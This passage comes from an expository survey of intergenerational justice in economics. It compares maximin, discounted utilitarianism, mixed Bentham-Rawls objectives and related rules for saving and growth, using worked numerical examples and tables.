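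Picchio tries to close this gap by asking how people behind the veil should handle the risk of being in the first generation. Here maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, rather than a way to rank futures by their worst-off generation, as it has been so far. Under this rule, each person picks the option with the best worst case. The worst case is being in the first generation, so a person who follows the rule votes against saving.

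Rawls thought this cautious rule made sense only under three conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is little to gain beyond what the rule guarantees, and some alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. Picchio accepts that nobody behind the veil can estimate the chance of being in the first generation, because nobody knows how many generations there will be. But growth offers large gains, and modest saving would not ruin even the first generation. Picchio argues that people should therefore use maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

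These are Picchio's illustrative income levels:

| Savings principle | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive saving | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Maximax ranks Rawls's two stages above no saving, because a later generation gets 5 instead of 2. But Rawls never offered people a third option, which Picchio calls the positive savings principle, where each generation keeps adding to capital even after just institutions are secure. Its best possible outcome is better still, so people behind the veil using maximax would choose continual growth, a conclusion Rawls explicitly tried to avoid.

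The argument works only if the first generation can bear its sacrifice. In the table, saving halves that generation's income, which would be intolerable for people close to subsistence, the people this dispute is about. Real saving could require a much smaller sacrifice, as Picchio assumes. The square-root economy gives this some support, since giving up half a percent of consumption is enough to start it growing. Where capital is less productive, the same sacrifice would produce slower growth, and a poor society might have to choose between a large sacrifice and a very long wait.

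Maximax is harder to defend. Picchio considers a plan that keeps every generation at 1 except the last, which inherits an enormous fortune. Maximax seems to recommend this plan because its best outcome beats all the others. Picchio replies that people can imagine being the first generation in a just society but not the last, because they think of society as continuing indefinitely. The reply fails if the plan is changed slightly, so that every generation before the hundredth lives at 1 and all later ones are richer than positive saving would have made them. Maximax still recommends ninety-nine generations of hardship, and nobody has to imagine the end of society.

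Picchio has a better answer to such plans, which is indirect reciprocity: each generation benefits from the one before and passes a benefit on to the one after. Positive saving fits this pattern for everyone except the first generation, while under the hundred-generation plan many generations give and never enjoy the results. But if reciprocity excludes the plan, it fills the role that Picchio gave to maximax. It also leaves the original problem unsolved, because the first generation still gets nothing in return.

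Picchio adds a political argument from the economist Benjamin Friedman, who links growth to healthy liberal institutions and stagnation to declining openness and trust. If Friedman is right, a maximin planner that kept a society at its starting level might weaken the institutions that let it stay there peacefully. Picchio acknowledges that the claim is controversial, but the growth models leave out this possible harm.

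Continual growth also has a physical limit if it comes from saving alone. In the square-root economy, no amount of capital can keep consumption above 10, so eventually each generation could add very little to what its parents had. Picchio accepts this and allows a very rich society to save so little that its children gain only marginally. With fixed technology, the dispute with Rawls is therefore mainly about where to stop. Rawls's society may settle at 5, while Picchio's moves slowly towards 10 and the maximin planner's stays at 1.9.

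## The defence of maximin between generations

Rawls and Picchio disagree about how far a society should raise its welfare. Defenders of maximin worry more that a society will live well today and leave its descendants unable to do the same. They point to economies where maximising a discounted sum of welfare, the usual alternative, lets consumption fall to nothing or nearly starves the first generations. Their replies to the objection that maximin causes stagnation are weaker on the whole, though one version of maximin lets a poor society grow without letting a rich one decline.

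### An economy that runs on oil

In the 1970s Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow studied an economy that depends on a resource it cannot replace, such as oil. Cairns and Martinet (2013), in *An Environmental-Economic Measure of Sustainable Development*, set out the model. Society has a stock K of machines, which never wear out, and a stock S of oil in the ground. It burns oil at a rate r and divides its output between consumption c and new machines, K̇:

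c + K̇ = K^α r^β

This is a Cobb–Douglas production function. The exponents α and β are the shares of output that would go to the owners of machines and oil in a competitive market. Nothing can be produced without oil, so society has to make a finite stock last forever by burning less each year and using more machines to compensate.

Whether this can work depends on the two exponents. To keep output at a constant level Y, society must burn oil at the rate

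r = Y^{1/β} K^{−α/β}

If the economy invests the same amount every year, its stock of machines, K, grows linearly and the oil it needs each year shrinks. The total oil needed over all time is finite only if machines' share of output, α, is larger than oil's share, β. In that case some positive level of consumption can last for ever. Otherwise, consumption gets arbitrarily close to zero in every possible future, so all futures rank equally under maximin and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

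When α is larger than β, the highest consumption that can last for ever is

c = (1 − β)(α − β)^{β/(1−β)} S^{β/(1−β)} K^{(α−β)/(1−β)}

With α = 0.4, β = 0.2, 10 units of machines and 8 units of oil, this comes to 1.6. Society produces 2 units a year, consumes 1.6 and invests the other 0.4.

| Year | Machines | Oil left | Oil burned per year | Return on machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
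| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0.32 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 25 | 20 | 4 | 0.08 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 75 | 40 | 2 | 0.02 | 2% | 1.6 |

The economist John Hartwick's 1977 rule is to invest exactly what a resource earns (its rent) and consume the rest. Oil earns a fifth of output here, which is 0.4, so 0.4 is the right amount to invest. Each generation uses up some oil and replaces it with machines of equal value, so the next can live just as well.

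A planner who discounts future welfare will not stay on this path. Everyone on it consumes the same amount, so the only reason to postpone consumption is the return it earns, and that return keeps falling. Once the return drops below the discount rate, the planner would do better to shift consumption to earlier years. This happens after about 42 years at a discount rate of 3% a year, and after nearly 2,000 years at Stern's rate of 0.1%. Dasgupta and Heal proved that, at any constant positive discount rate, the best plan lets consumption decline towards zero.

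This is a strong objection to discounting at a constant rate, since people in the distant future end up with almost nothing when they could have had 1.6. It is a weaker argument for maximin, which would, as usual, keep a poor society poor. A society with a quarter of the machines and a quarter of the oil could sustain only 0.8, and a maximin planner would hold it there. Cairns and Martinet cite later work by Geir Asheim and co-authors showing that consumption in such an economy can keep rising if earlier generations consume less than they could sustain.

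### What growth can demand of the first generations

Maximising a discounted sum of welfare can also be too hard on the earliest generations. *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, by Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, shows this with an economy that grows through education. Each generation divides its skilled labour between production, leisure and teaching, and each unit of skill spent on teaching gives the next generation ξ units. If the first generation lowers its own welfare to teach more, welfare can then grow forever at any rate below ξ − 1.

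The planner discounts only for the chance that humanity dies out, with a factor φ close to 1. If φξ is above 1, which Llavador and colleagues think is realistic, the discounted sum is infinite on the fastest-growing paths. They estimate ξ at about 20, on the rough assumption that one worker in twenty is a teacher.

Llavador and colleagues use an overtaking criterion to compare futures with infinite totals. One future is at least as good as another if every generation after some date is at least as well off in it, and the discounted total up to that date is at least as high. A faster-growing path always wins this comparison in the end. But growing faster for ever means giving up more at the start, and as the growth rate approaches its limit, the first generation's welfare approaches zero. A maximin planner in the same economy gives every generation the same welfare, at the highest level that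 can last. They find this far more appealing.

The result is so extreme partly because welfare in their model doubles whenever consumption and leisure double. If extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, a planner has less reason to make poor people give up consumption for rich descendants. *Sustainable growth* (Asheim, 2016) gives formulas for this in a simpler economy, where capital multiplies by a factor A in each generation and the planner does not discount at all. Consumption then grows by a factor of A^{1/η} per generation, where η measures the planner's aversion to inequality. If capital doubles each generation, the planner saves 88% of net output when η is 1.1, 41% when it is 2 and 19% when it is 4. As η rises without limit, saving approaches zero and the plan approaches maximin.

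A planner can avoid starving the first generation by caring more about inequality, without adopting maximin. But when returns to capital diminish, the undiscounted sum may have no best plan. In one of Asheim's examples, where capital earns a third of output, a best plan exists only if η is above 3, and the planner then saves less than a third of output.

### Measuring what can last

Cairns and Martinet defend a more modest use of maximin. They measure sustainability by the maximin value, which is the highest welfare that society could guarantee to everyone from now on. This value depends only on society's current stocks, so a government can calculate it without following a maximin plan. If the value is falling, the present generation is living at the expense of later ones.

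Their simplest example is a fishery. Let x be the stock of fish, as a share of the most that the water can support. Without fishing, the stock grows at the rate x(1 − x), and a fleet that catches fish at that rate keeps the stock constant. Growth is fastest at half the maximum stock, where the fleet can take 0.25 per unit of time for ever. A unit of time is long enough for a tiny unfished stock to grow to about 2.7 times its size. The maximin value is therefore 0.25 for any stock of at least one half, and x(1 − x) for any smaller stock.

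Suppose the stock starts at its maximum and the fleet catches fish at a rate of 0.9 times the stock. At first this does no lasting harm, because the stock is larger than it needs to be. After about 1.2 units of time the stock falls below one half, and the maximin value also starts to fall. By time 5.9 the stock is down to 0.2, and the fleet is still catching 0.18, although the most it could catch indefinitely is 0.16.

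A maximin planner who took over at this point would set the catch at 0.16 and keep it there. Cairns and Martinet accept that this could be a poverty trap. The alternative is to reduce fishing to a rate of 0.5x. The catch drops to 0.10 at once, but the stock recovers, and within two units of time the catch is back to 0.16 and rising towards 0.25. Throughout the recovery, the catch stays below the maximin value, which rises from 0.16 towards 0.25.

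Cairns and Martinet prove that the maximin value can rise only while present welfare is below it, and that this holds well beyond fisheries. The exceptions are special cases where no small change in decisions could raise present welfare. *Growth and long-run sustainability* (Cairns and Martinet, 2021) adds that growth must stop when welfare reaches the maximin value, because any further rise could not last.

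Consuming less than the maximin value is not enough, because society also has to invest what it saves. Suppose the people in the oil economy consume 1.5 a year, less than the 1.6 they could sustain, but build no new machines. They burn less oil than before but still run out after about 105 years. A government that compared only consumption with the maximin value would notice no problem for the first 24 years, until the value fell below 1.5. It also needs to track whether the value is rising or falling. In this example, the value holds steady when machines increase by the same percentage as oil declines.

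The World Bank's "genuine savings" measure has a similar purpose. It adds up changes in all of a country's assets, including natural ones, usually valued at prices derived from a discounted sum of welfare. Cairns and Martinet warn that this measure can be positive even when consumption is too high to last. They propose using maximin prices instead, which measure how much an extra unit of each asset would add to the maximin value, though they admit these are hard to calculate even in simple models.

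Maximin is compatible with growth when used as a measure. But a government that uses it this way still needs a reason other than maximin to choose 0.10 over 0.16 for the people fishing today. Cairns and Martinet say that growth requires a sacrifice from earlier generations.

John Roemer, one of the three economists behind the education model, has suggested treating the maximin level as a right, in a passage Asheim quotes. No generation may push later ones below that level, but a generation may give up part of its own share, and people often want their children to live better than they did. Llavador and colleagues turn this into a rule in which the planner chooses a growth rate g, then makes the first generation as well off as possible while welfare grows at that rate for ever. If capital doubles each generation and society starts with one unit, maximin gives every generation 1. With g at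 10%, the first generation gets 0.9, the second 0.99 and the third 1.09.

This answer is attractive when the first generation volunteers. But a planner who picks g on its behalf is imposing a sacrifice, and the rule does not determine how large g should be. Asheim also points out that if returns to capital fall towards zero as capital accumulates, no constant growth rate can last for ever, so the rule selects no plan.

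### Savers who live to be repaid

Other economists kept maximin as the objective and changed what counts as a generation's welfare. The stagnation result assumes that a generation gets nothing back from what it saves. According to HET Website, Phelps and Riley's *Rawlsian Growth* (1978) drops this assumption by letting generations overlap. People who save when young can then receive part of the proceeds when old, so a maximin planner may have them save.

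The production function f(k) = 4√k illustrates how much growth this allows. Society starts with one unit of capital and has 3 units to consume in each period, 1.5 for the young and 1.5 for the old. Suppose the planner maximises the lowest lifetime welfare of any generation, ln c + ln d, and lets the people who are already old keep their 1.5. Under the best plan, the young consume 1.19 and leave 1.31 units of capital for the next period. They then consume 2.08 in old age, which makes them as well off over their lives as if they had consumed about 5% more than 1.5 in both periods. Every later generation consumes the same amounts in youth and old age.

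Growth stops after that one step. The second generation starts with more capital, but it also has to provide 2.08 for the old instead of 1.5. This leaves 2.5 units to divide between its own consumption when young and investment. The first generation had the same amount to divide, so the planner makes the same choice. Net output settles at about 3.27, well below the golden rule's 4.

Even this small gain depends on people accepting a poorer youth in exchange for a richer old age. If they cared only about the worse of the two periods, the planner would leave everyone at 1.5 in both.

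### Concern for a few descendants

Arrow and Dasgupta tried another route, taking up Rawls's suggestion that people care about their descendants. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, restate Arrow's version. Each generation consumes part of its capital, and the rest multiplies by γ before the next generation receives it:

k_{t+1} = γ(k_t − c_t)

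In Arrow's model, a generation's welfare depends on its own consumption and that of the next n − 1 generations, with smaller weights for more distant ones. He assumes that capital is productive enough to outweigh those smaller weights, so people prefer to pass something on to their children if they would otherwise consume as much as them.

Arrow proved that the best maximin plan then has a saw-tooth shape. Consumption rises for n generations, drops back to where it began and repeats the pattern. Over each cycle, society consumes just enough to return capital to its starting level. People save for their descendants, but the economy does not grow in the long run.

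In this example, γ = 2 and the economy starts with two units of capital, so every generation could consume 1 for ever. Each generation cares about its own consumption and its children's, and its welfare is ln c_t + 0.8 ln c_{t+1}. The table compares Arrow's plan with three others.

| Rule | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep capital constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No growth |
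| Arrow's maximin plan | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.33 | Repeats for ever |
| Arrow's plan, recalculated by each generation | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.32 | Grows by a sixth each generation |
| Each generation chooses its own saving | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Falls by a ninth each generation |

The first generation consumes 0.83 because it values its children having 1.33. For that generation, the plan is as good as if both generations had consumed about 1.03. But when the children take over, they inherit 2.33 units of capital, and a planner who applies maximin afresh no longer has to consider their parents. The best plan from that date starts a new cycle, in which the children consume 0.97 instead of 1.33 so that their own children can have more. This is called time inconsistency, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the planner applies the same rule again later.

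If every generation recalculates the maximin plan, the economy grows instead of stagnating. But the first generation sacrificed consumption so that its children would consume 1.33, and they consume only 0.97. By its own standards, the first generation, which the rule is supposed to protect, ends up worse off than if nobody had saved more than was needed to keep capital constant.

Dasgupta looked for saving rates that no generation would want to change. In the solution that Simmons describes, each generation chooses the rate it likes best, taking the next generation's rate as given. This removes the inconsistency, but in the example each generation saves too little to maintain its capital, so consumption falls steadily, though it would rise if capital were more productive. Simmons also notes that the outcome can be inefficient, meaning that another plan might help some generations without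 harming any. Because this approach permits lasting decline, it gives up the main advantage that defenders claim for maximin.

Arrow also disliked the saw-tooth and doubted that it matched any intuitive idea of justice. Suga and Udagawa show that it follows from principles that sound fair. One of these, Hammond equity, applies when a change affects only two generations. If the worse-off one gains and is still no better off than the other, society should not count the change as a loss. They extend this principle to groups of neighbouring generations, since giving more to one also pleases the ancestors who care about it. The extended principle and two much weaker conditions together imply the saw-tooth. Their proof supports the plan, but someone who finds the saw-tooth unjust could equally take it as a reason to reject the extended principle.

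### Concern for the whole line

Guillermo Calvo argued in 1978 that Arrow and Dasgupta had modelled family feeling in the wrong way. If parents care about their children's welfare, and the children care about *their* children's, then the parents indirectly care about every later generation. Calvo therefore wrote the welfare of generation t as

W_t = u(c_t) + βW_{t+1}

which works out as a discounted sum of utilities over the whole future, starting from t. The planner maximises the lowest W_t. A future that goes well for a while and then declines scores badly, because the generation living just before the decline has a low W_t.

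Asheim describes the result in an economy with diminishing returns. If society starts with little capital, Calvo's planner chooses the same growing path as a planner who maximises an ordinary discounted sum. Capital rises towards the modified golden rule level, where one more unit of capital adds just enough future output to make up for discounting (βf′(k) = 1). If society starts above that level, the discounting planner would run capital down, but Calvo's planner holds everyone's consumption constant.

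With f(k) = 4√k, logarithmic utility and one unit of capital, maximin without altruism keeps consumption at 3. If β is 0.9, Calvo's planner has the first generation consume 2.2, the second 2.95 and the third 3.42, and consumption approaches 3.96. If β is 0.3, people care too little about their descendants to make growth worthwhile, and consumption stays at 3. Maximising a discounted sum with the same β would give the first generation 3.4, and consumption would then fall towards 2.04. Under Calvo's planner, consumption in this example grows only if β is above one half, and it never falls.

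This reply to the charge of stagnation allows more growth than any of the others. But despite the name "maximin", it cuts the first generation's consumption by more than a quarter, to below what any generation would have consumed under stagnation. The planner does not count this as a loss because it assumes that the first generation takes enough satisfaction in its descendants' future to make up for it. If real people care less about their descendants than β implies, the planner has left the poorest generation worse off.

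Calvo's plan is time-consistent in this economy. While consumption is growing, the current generation has the lowest welfare, so the planner maximises that generation's discounted sum, and the same path also maximises the next generation's sum. A plan can be time-inconsistent when the best path for the first generation includes a later fall. HET Website gives the example of a plan that makes the second and third generations rich and everyone after them poorer. The first generation may like this plan because the fall is far away and heavily discounted, but the third generation, with the fall just ahead, would rather change it.

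How often this happens depends on the economy. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, found that the best plan may or may not be consistent when generations' preferences conflict, and corrected part of an earlier result. Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*, showed that when production relies on an exhaustible resource, combining maximin with this kind of altruism gives inconsistent plans for some starting stocks. Asheim's remedy is again an equilibrium, a plan that each generation is willing to follow given what later ones will do.

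In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim compares Calvo's rule with sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which discounts the welfare of later generations when they are better off than the present one. When they are worse off, it gives no weight to extra welfare for the present. In the economy with diminishing returns, it selects the same path as Calvo's rule, growing when capital is scarce and holding steady when it is abundant. It is also always time-consistent and does not rely on assumptions about how much parents love their children. A planner therefore does not need maximin to rule out decline while still letting the poor become better off.

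## Objectives that add the minimum to the sum

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism lets a poor society grow, but it requires as much sacrifice from the first generation as an ordinary discounted sum does. The mixed objective, which adds the lowest welfare, multiplied by a weight *a*, to the discounted sum, requires less. If capital is productive enough, the best plan under this objective still takes a poor society out of poverty. But later planners will want to change that plan, even if they have the same objective.

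### Three kinds of dictatorship

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long arrived at the mixed objective by asking whose welfare is left out when futures are ranked. They built on the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, who objected in 1996 to both a "dictatorship of the present", in which nothing that happens to generations beyond some date can reverse the ranking of two futures, and a "dictatorship of the future", in which only the remote future counts.

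A discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present if welfare has upper and lower limits. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 10 and β is 0.9. One future gives the first generation 6 and every later generation 5, while a second gives every generation 5. The sum ranks the first future higher by one point. If welfare in the first future fell to zero after the hundredth generation, that future would lose 0.0013 points and still rank higher. Under the mixed objective with a = 1, it would lose another five points because the minimum would fall from 5 to 0, and it would rank lower.

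Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long add a third dictatorship, the "dictatorship of the least advantaged", where the ranking depends only on the worst-off generation. Pure maximin is one by definition. The mixed objective avoids all three dictatorships, but so does any version with a positive weight on the minimum, even one millionth. The conditions therefore support including the minimum but don't determine how much weight it should get.

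Their positive argument returns to Rawls's idea that people behind the veil of ignorance represent family lines. A family line is in one way like a single person, who may reasonably care less about later consumption. But it also consists of many people, and the least fortunate of them have a special claim. The comparison with a single person is the weaker half of the argument, because the descendants who lose from discounting are not the ancestors who gain. Rawls would not have accepted it either. Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016) point out in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* that he thought a preference for earlier welfare had no ethical appeal of its own.

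### Doubt about how to discount

The same formula follows from a planner's uncertainty about how to weight generations. Ha-Huy and Nguyen imagine a planner who thinks that the ordinary discount weights, (1 − β)βᵗ, are probably right but has some doubt, measured by λ between 0 and 1. The planner takes seriously every set of weights that mixes the ordinary ones, with share 1 − λ, and any others at all, with share λ. To be cautious, the planner judges each future by the weights that make it look worst. Those put the whole doubtful share on the worst-off generation, so the value of a future is

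(1 − λ)(1 − β) Σ βᵗu(c_t) + λ inf u(c_t)

Dividing by (1 − λ)(1 − β) gives the mixed objective, with

a = λ / ((1 − λ)(1 − β))

When β is 0.9, a weight of 10 corresponds to a λ of one half. The reasoning follows Araujo and co-authors' work on wary consumers, with generations replacing the dates in one consumer's life.

Whether the planner ends up with growth depends on the form of its doubt about the discount factor. Suppose it doesn't settle on one factor, but judges each future by whichever factor in some range makes that future look worst. Ha-Huy (2022) proves in *A tale of two Rawlsian criteria* that a rule of this kind, with multiple discount factors, leads to the same path as pure maximin.

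For any starting stock below the golden rule, there is one discount factor, 1/f′(k_0), at which an ordinary discounting planner would keep capital constant. At that factor every other path is worse than stagnation, while a constant path is equally good at every factor, so stagnation has the best worst case whenever the range includes that factor. With a return of 1.2 per unit of capital, the factor is about 0.83. A planner who is unsure which factor between 0.8 and 0.9 to use, and guards against the worst case in that range, therefore keeps a poor society poor. A planner who favours 0.9 but gives a half share to all other possible weightings together lets it grow.

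### Finding the best path

The minimum depends on the whole path, so the problem is hard to solve one generation at a time. Ha-Huy and Nguyen avoid this difficulty by fixing the minimum first.

Let m be the highest welfare that the planner could guarantee to everyone. For a society below the golden rule, this is u(f(k_0) − k_0), the welfare under stagnation. The planner picks a number ε and maximises the ordinary discounted sum subject to a floor of m − ε on every generation's welfare. Call the maximised sum W(ε). A lower floor leaves more room to invest, so W rises with ε, but each further reduction raises W by less than the one before.

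It remains to choose ε, by maximising

W(ε) + a(m − ε)

At the best interior choice, W′(ε) = a, so lowering the floor slightly further would raise the sum by as much as it reduced the weighted minimum.

In an example economy, output is 1.2 times capital, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, β is 0.9 and society starts with one unit of capital. Under stagnation everyone consumes 0.2. If ε is 0.1, the floor is 0.2 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.181. An ordinary discounting planner would have each generation consume 12% of the capital stock, which would give the first generation only 0.12, so the floor binds. The first generation consumes 0.181 and leaves 1.019 units of capital. The second also consumes 0.181 and leaves 1.042.

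The saving compounds, and capital reaches 1.61 after eleven generations at the floor. From then on, 12% of capital exceeds the floor, so the planner switches to the ordinary discounted rule. The twelfth generation consumes 0.193, the thirteenth 0.209, and consumption keeps growing by 8% per generation. An ε of 0.1 is best when a is about 4.5.

### Why no finite weight stops the growth

Ha-Huy and Nguyen prove that the mixed planner always accepts some sacrifice if f′(k_0) is above 1/β, however large a is. In the example, savings grow by a factor of 1.2 from one generation to the next while discounting multiplies their value by 0.9, so their discounted value rises by 8% for each generation they stay invested. A heavier weight on the minimum leads the planner to choose a smaller sacrifice and a longer wait for the reward, but a small enough sacrifice with a long enough wait is always worthwhile.

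| Weight a | Corresponding doubt λ | First generation's consumption | Generations that consume less than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discounted sum) | 0 | 0.120 | 7 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.155 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 31% | 0.181 | 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.192 | 16 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.1999 | 38 |
| Minimum only | 100% | 0.200 | 0 |

Raising the weight on the minimum makes each generation's loss smaller, but more generations bear one. At a weight of 100, each of the first 38 generations gives up less than a tenth of one percent of its consumption before growth at 8% begins. Only a pure maximin planner would impose no loss at all.

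With a weight of 4.5, the delay leaves everyone from the twelfth generation onwards consuming about 31% less than under the discounted sum, as if growth had started nearly five generations later. In an economy with diminishing returns, this shortfall closes because both planners build capital up to the modified golden rule, though the mixed planner gets there later. Figuieres and colleagues prove, for a broad class of such growing economies, that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is no larger under the mixed objective than under the discounted sum.

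Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long simulate a more conventional economy that starts with half the capital of the modified golden rule. The table gives consumption as a share of its level at the modified golden rule.

| Objective | First generation | When consumption passes the maximin level |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 71% | After about 5 generations |
| Mixed | 83% | After about 8 generations |
| Maximin | 89% | Never |

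Under the mixed planner, consumption stays at 83% for about five generations, then begins to rise. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long's discount rate of 5% makes the weights inside the sum add up to 20, so the minimum gets only 1/21 of the total weight, although they describe the two parts of their objective as equally weighted. Even this small weight raises the first generation's consumption by about 17%.

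### When capital is less productive

If f′(k_0) is below 1/β, a discounting planner runs capital down. This can happen even when a society's capital is still below the golden rule level. Putting weight on the minimum can then limit the decline, but no weight is large enough to make capital grow.

Suppose output is 1.05 times capital and β is still 0.9. A society with one unit of capital could consume 0.05 for ever. The discounted sum gives the first generation 0.105 instead, and consumption then falls by 5.5% per generation towards zero. Ha-Huy and Nguyen's formula for this kind of economy, where output is A times capital and welfare is logarithmic, gives the weight at which the planner keeps capital constant:

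a = (1 − βA) / ((A − 1)(1 − β))

Here the weight is 11. Suppose the first generation consumes an extra 0.001, which raises its consumption by 2%. Every later generation then inherits 0.1% less capital and consumes 0.1% less. The weights on later generations add up to 9, so the discounted sum gains 2% and loses 0.9%, a net gain of 1.1%. The minimum falls by 0.1%, so that loss needs a weight of 11 to cancel the gain.

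Below the threshold, the planner allows some decline and then stops it, so the society ends up poorer than it had to be but does not collapse. With a weight of 5, consumption falls from 0.07 in the first generation to 0.046 in the ninth and stays there. With a weight of 1, the decline lasts for 23 generations and ends at 0.026.

A natural resource that grows back slowly raises the same problem. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long model a resource, such as a forest, that people both harvest and enjoy for itself. The stock starts at its natural maximum of 12,000 units. The discounting planner runs it down towards 3,000, while the maximin planner stops at 8,000. The mixed planner, again with one part in 21 of the weight on the minimum, stops at 5,400 after about 120 generations. In their model of ordinary capital, where society starts with 50% more than the modified golden rule stock, the same weight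 has much less effect, leaving later generations only half a percent more consumption than the discounted sum does.

### Why later planners revise the plan

The best floor depends on how much capital society has now. When the second generation starts with more capital than the first had, a planner who reapplies the mixed objective to that generation and all later ones will set a higher floor. The old plan is no longer best, so the mixed objective is time-inconsistent. Ha-Huy and Nguyen acknowledge this, as do Figuieres and colleagues, but neither paper works out what happens when planners keep revising.

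In the economy with a return of 1.2, doubling the starting capital doubles consumption at every date in the best plan, so a planner with a weight of about 4.5 always sets the floor at 18.1% of current capital. Under the original plan, the second generation would consume 0.181, the same as the first. After the planner recalculates, the second generation consumes 0.184, and the floor rises again for the third. Capital and consumption grow by only 1.9% per generation, and the faster growth that justified the first generation's sacrifice never happens.

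Planners might instead foresee that their successors will apply the same objective. Suppose each expects later planners to maintain whatever capital they inherit. A generation that saves an extra 0.001 loses 0.5% of its consumption, and because it is the worst off, this loss counts 1 + a times. Every later generation gains 0.1%, which adds 0.9% to the discounted sum. If a is above 0.8, the loss outweighs the gain, so each planner keeps capital constant, as the others expect, and stagnation is an equilibrium.

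The table shows consumption when a is about 4.5.

| Planner | 1st generation | 12th | 31st | 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 5.63 |
| Mixed, original plan kept | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 3.89 |
| Mixed, recalculated by each generation | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Mixed, each generation expects no further saving | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The proof that any finite weight allows growth therefore assumes that planners keep to the original plan. If planners recalculate, a weight of 10 gives growth of 0.8% per generation, and a weight of 100 gives about 0.01%, which is hard to tell from stagnation. At a weight of 10, the first planner would have preferred permanent stagnation to what its successors do, because the early sacrifice benefits later generations so little.

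Recalculation is more dangerous when capital is unproductive. With a return of 1.05 and a weight of 5, the original plan stops the decline at 0.046. But if each generation's planner recalculates, each consumes 7% of current capital, so capital shrinks by 2% per generation and tends to zero. Each planner intends to stop the decline later, but the next planner postpones the stop again. Without a binding commitment, only a weight of at least 11 prevents this collapse, because every new planner then chooses to keep capital constant.

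### Other rules for the same problem

Leximin is the smallest departure from pure maximin. It compares paths by their worst-off generation, then by their second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. This does not help a poor society, because stagnation is the only path there that maximises the minimum, so the planner has no tie to break. Asheim and Mitra (2009), in *Sustainability and Discounted Utilitarianism in Models of Economic Growth*, warn that leximin may perpetuate poverty.

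Leximin can also favour less growth among plans that involve a sacrifice. In the square-root economy, maximin is indifferent between a plan that ends at 1.99 and one that ends at 10. Leximin prefers the plan that ends at 1.99, because only one generation consumes 1.8 under it, compared with 22 under the other.

Ha-Huy and Nguyen also study an objective that combines the welfare of the worst-off and best-off generations and leaves out the sum. A poor society then has many best plans, and in all of them capital rises and falls for ever. With f(k) = 4√k, logarithmic welfare, one unit of capital at the start and a weight of 0.68 on the best-off generation, nobody consumes less than 2.5. Long periods of saving push capital up towards 10.4 units, after which a single generation can consume about 12.3 and leave 0.6 units of capital to the next. The generations that save gain nothing from this. Figuieres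 and colleagues prove that capital moves in only one direction on the mixed objective's best path, so that objective avoids these swings.

Chichilnisky's own proposal adds the welfare level that society approaches in the distant future to the discounted sum. In the standard growth model, this objective has no best plan. With f(k) = 4√k and β = 0.9, maximising the discounted sum alone leads to a stock of 3.24 units, which supports consumption of 3.96, while the distant future would be best off with a stock of 4 units and consumption of 4. Moving from the first stock to the second means giving up 0.76 units of consumption. Delaying the move by a generation reduces the discounted loss and leaves the distant future unchanged, so any plan that includes the move can be improved by delaying it, but a plan that delays it for ever loses the distant future's gain.

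In *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, Asheim and Ekeland (2014) look for plans that each generation would follow given what later ones will do, because no best plan exists and planners would revise any plan they made. In a draft that leaves some proofs unfinished, they find that a poor society grows exactly as it would under the discounted sum, while a society that starts rich may conserve more. Concern for the distant future does not discourage saving in the poor society, because no single generation's choice changes where society ends up. Concern for the minimum does discourage it, because a poor generation that saves lowers the minimum immediately.

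Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim's rank-discounted utilitarianism sorts generations from worst off to best off before discounting, so the worst off get the largest weight whenever they live. With β = 0.2, the plain discounted sum ranked the stream (6, 6, 3) above (5, 5, 5). Rank discounting reorders the first stream as (3, 6, 6), which scores 4.44, below the equal stream's 6.2. If welfare rises over time, ordering by rank is the same as ordering by date, and the rule reduces to an ordinary discounted sum.

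Figuieres and colleagues list rank discounting among the time-inconsistent rules, while Asheim and Ekeland call its best paths time-consistent in the standard growth model. These claims are compatible. The rule can be inconsistent in general, but the best path in that model never declines, so later planners have no reason to change it.

Asheim and Mitra define sustainable discounted utilitarianism recursively. Let V be the value of the future from the next generation onwards, and let β be the discount factor. If the present generation's welfare u is no higher than V, the value of the whole stream is (1 − β)u + βV. If u is higher, the value is V. They prove that, in the standard growth model and in the oil economy, this rule selects the same path as maximising a discounted sum of welfare subject to consumption never falling. In the oil economy, consumption may rise at first, while machines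 are scarce and productive, and then stays constant for ever.

The table compares the rules for a poor society in the standard growth model, where capital is productive but returns diminish.

| Rule | What happens to the poor society | Does a best plan exist? | Would later planners keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin or leximin | Stays at its starting level | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed objective | Grows after a period of equal, slightly lower consumption | Yes | Not in general |
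| Chichilnisky's objective | Grows in equilibrium | No | No plan to keep |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Grows as under the discounted sum | Yes | Yes |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Grows as under the discounted sum | Yes | Yes |
| Required growth rate | Grows for as long as the rate is feasible | Only if the rate can last | Yes, if the rate can last |

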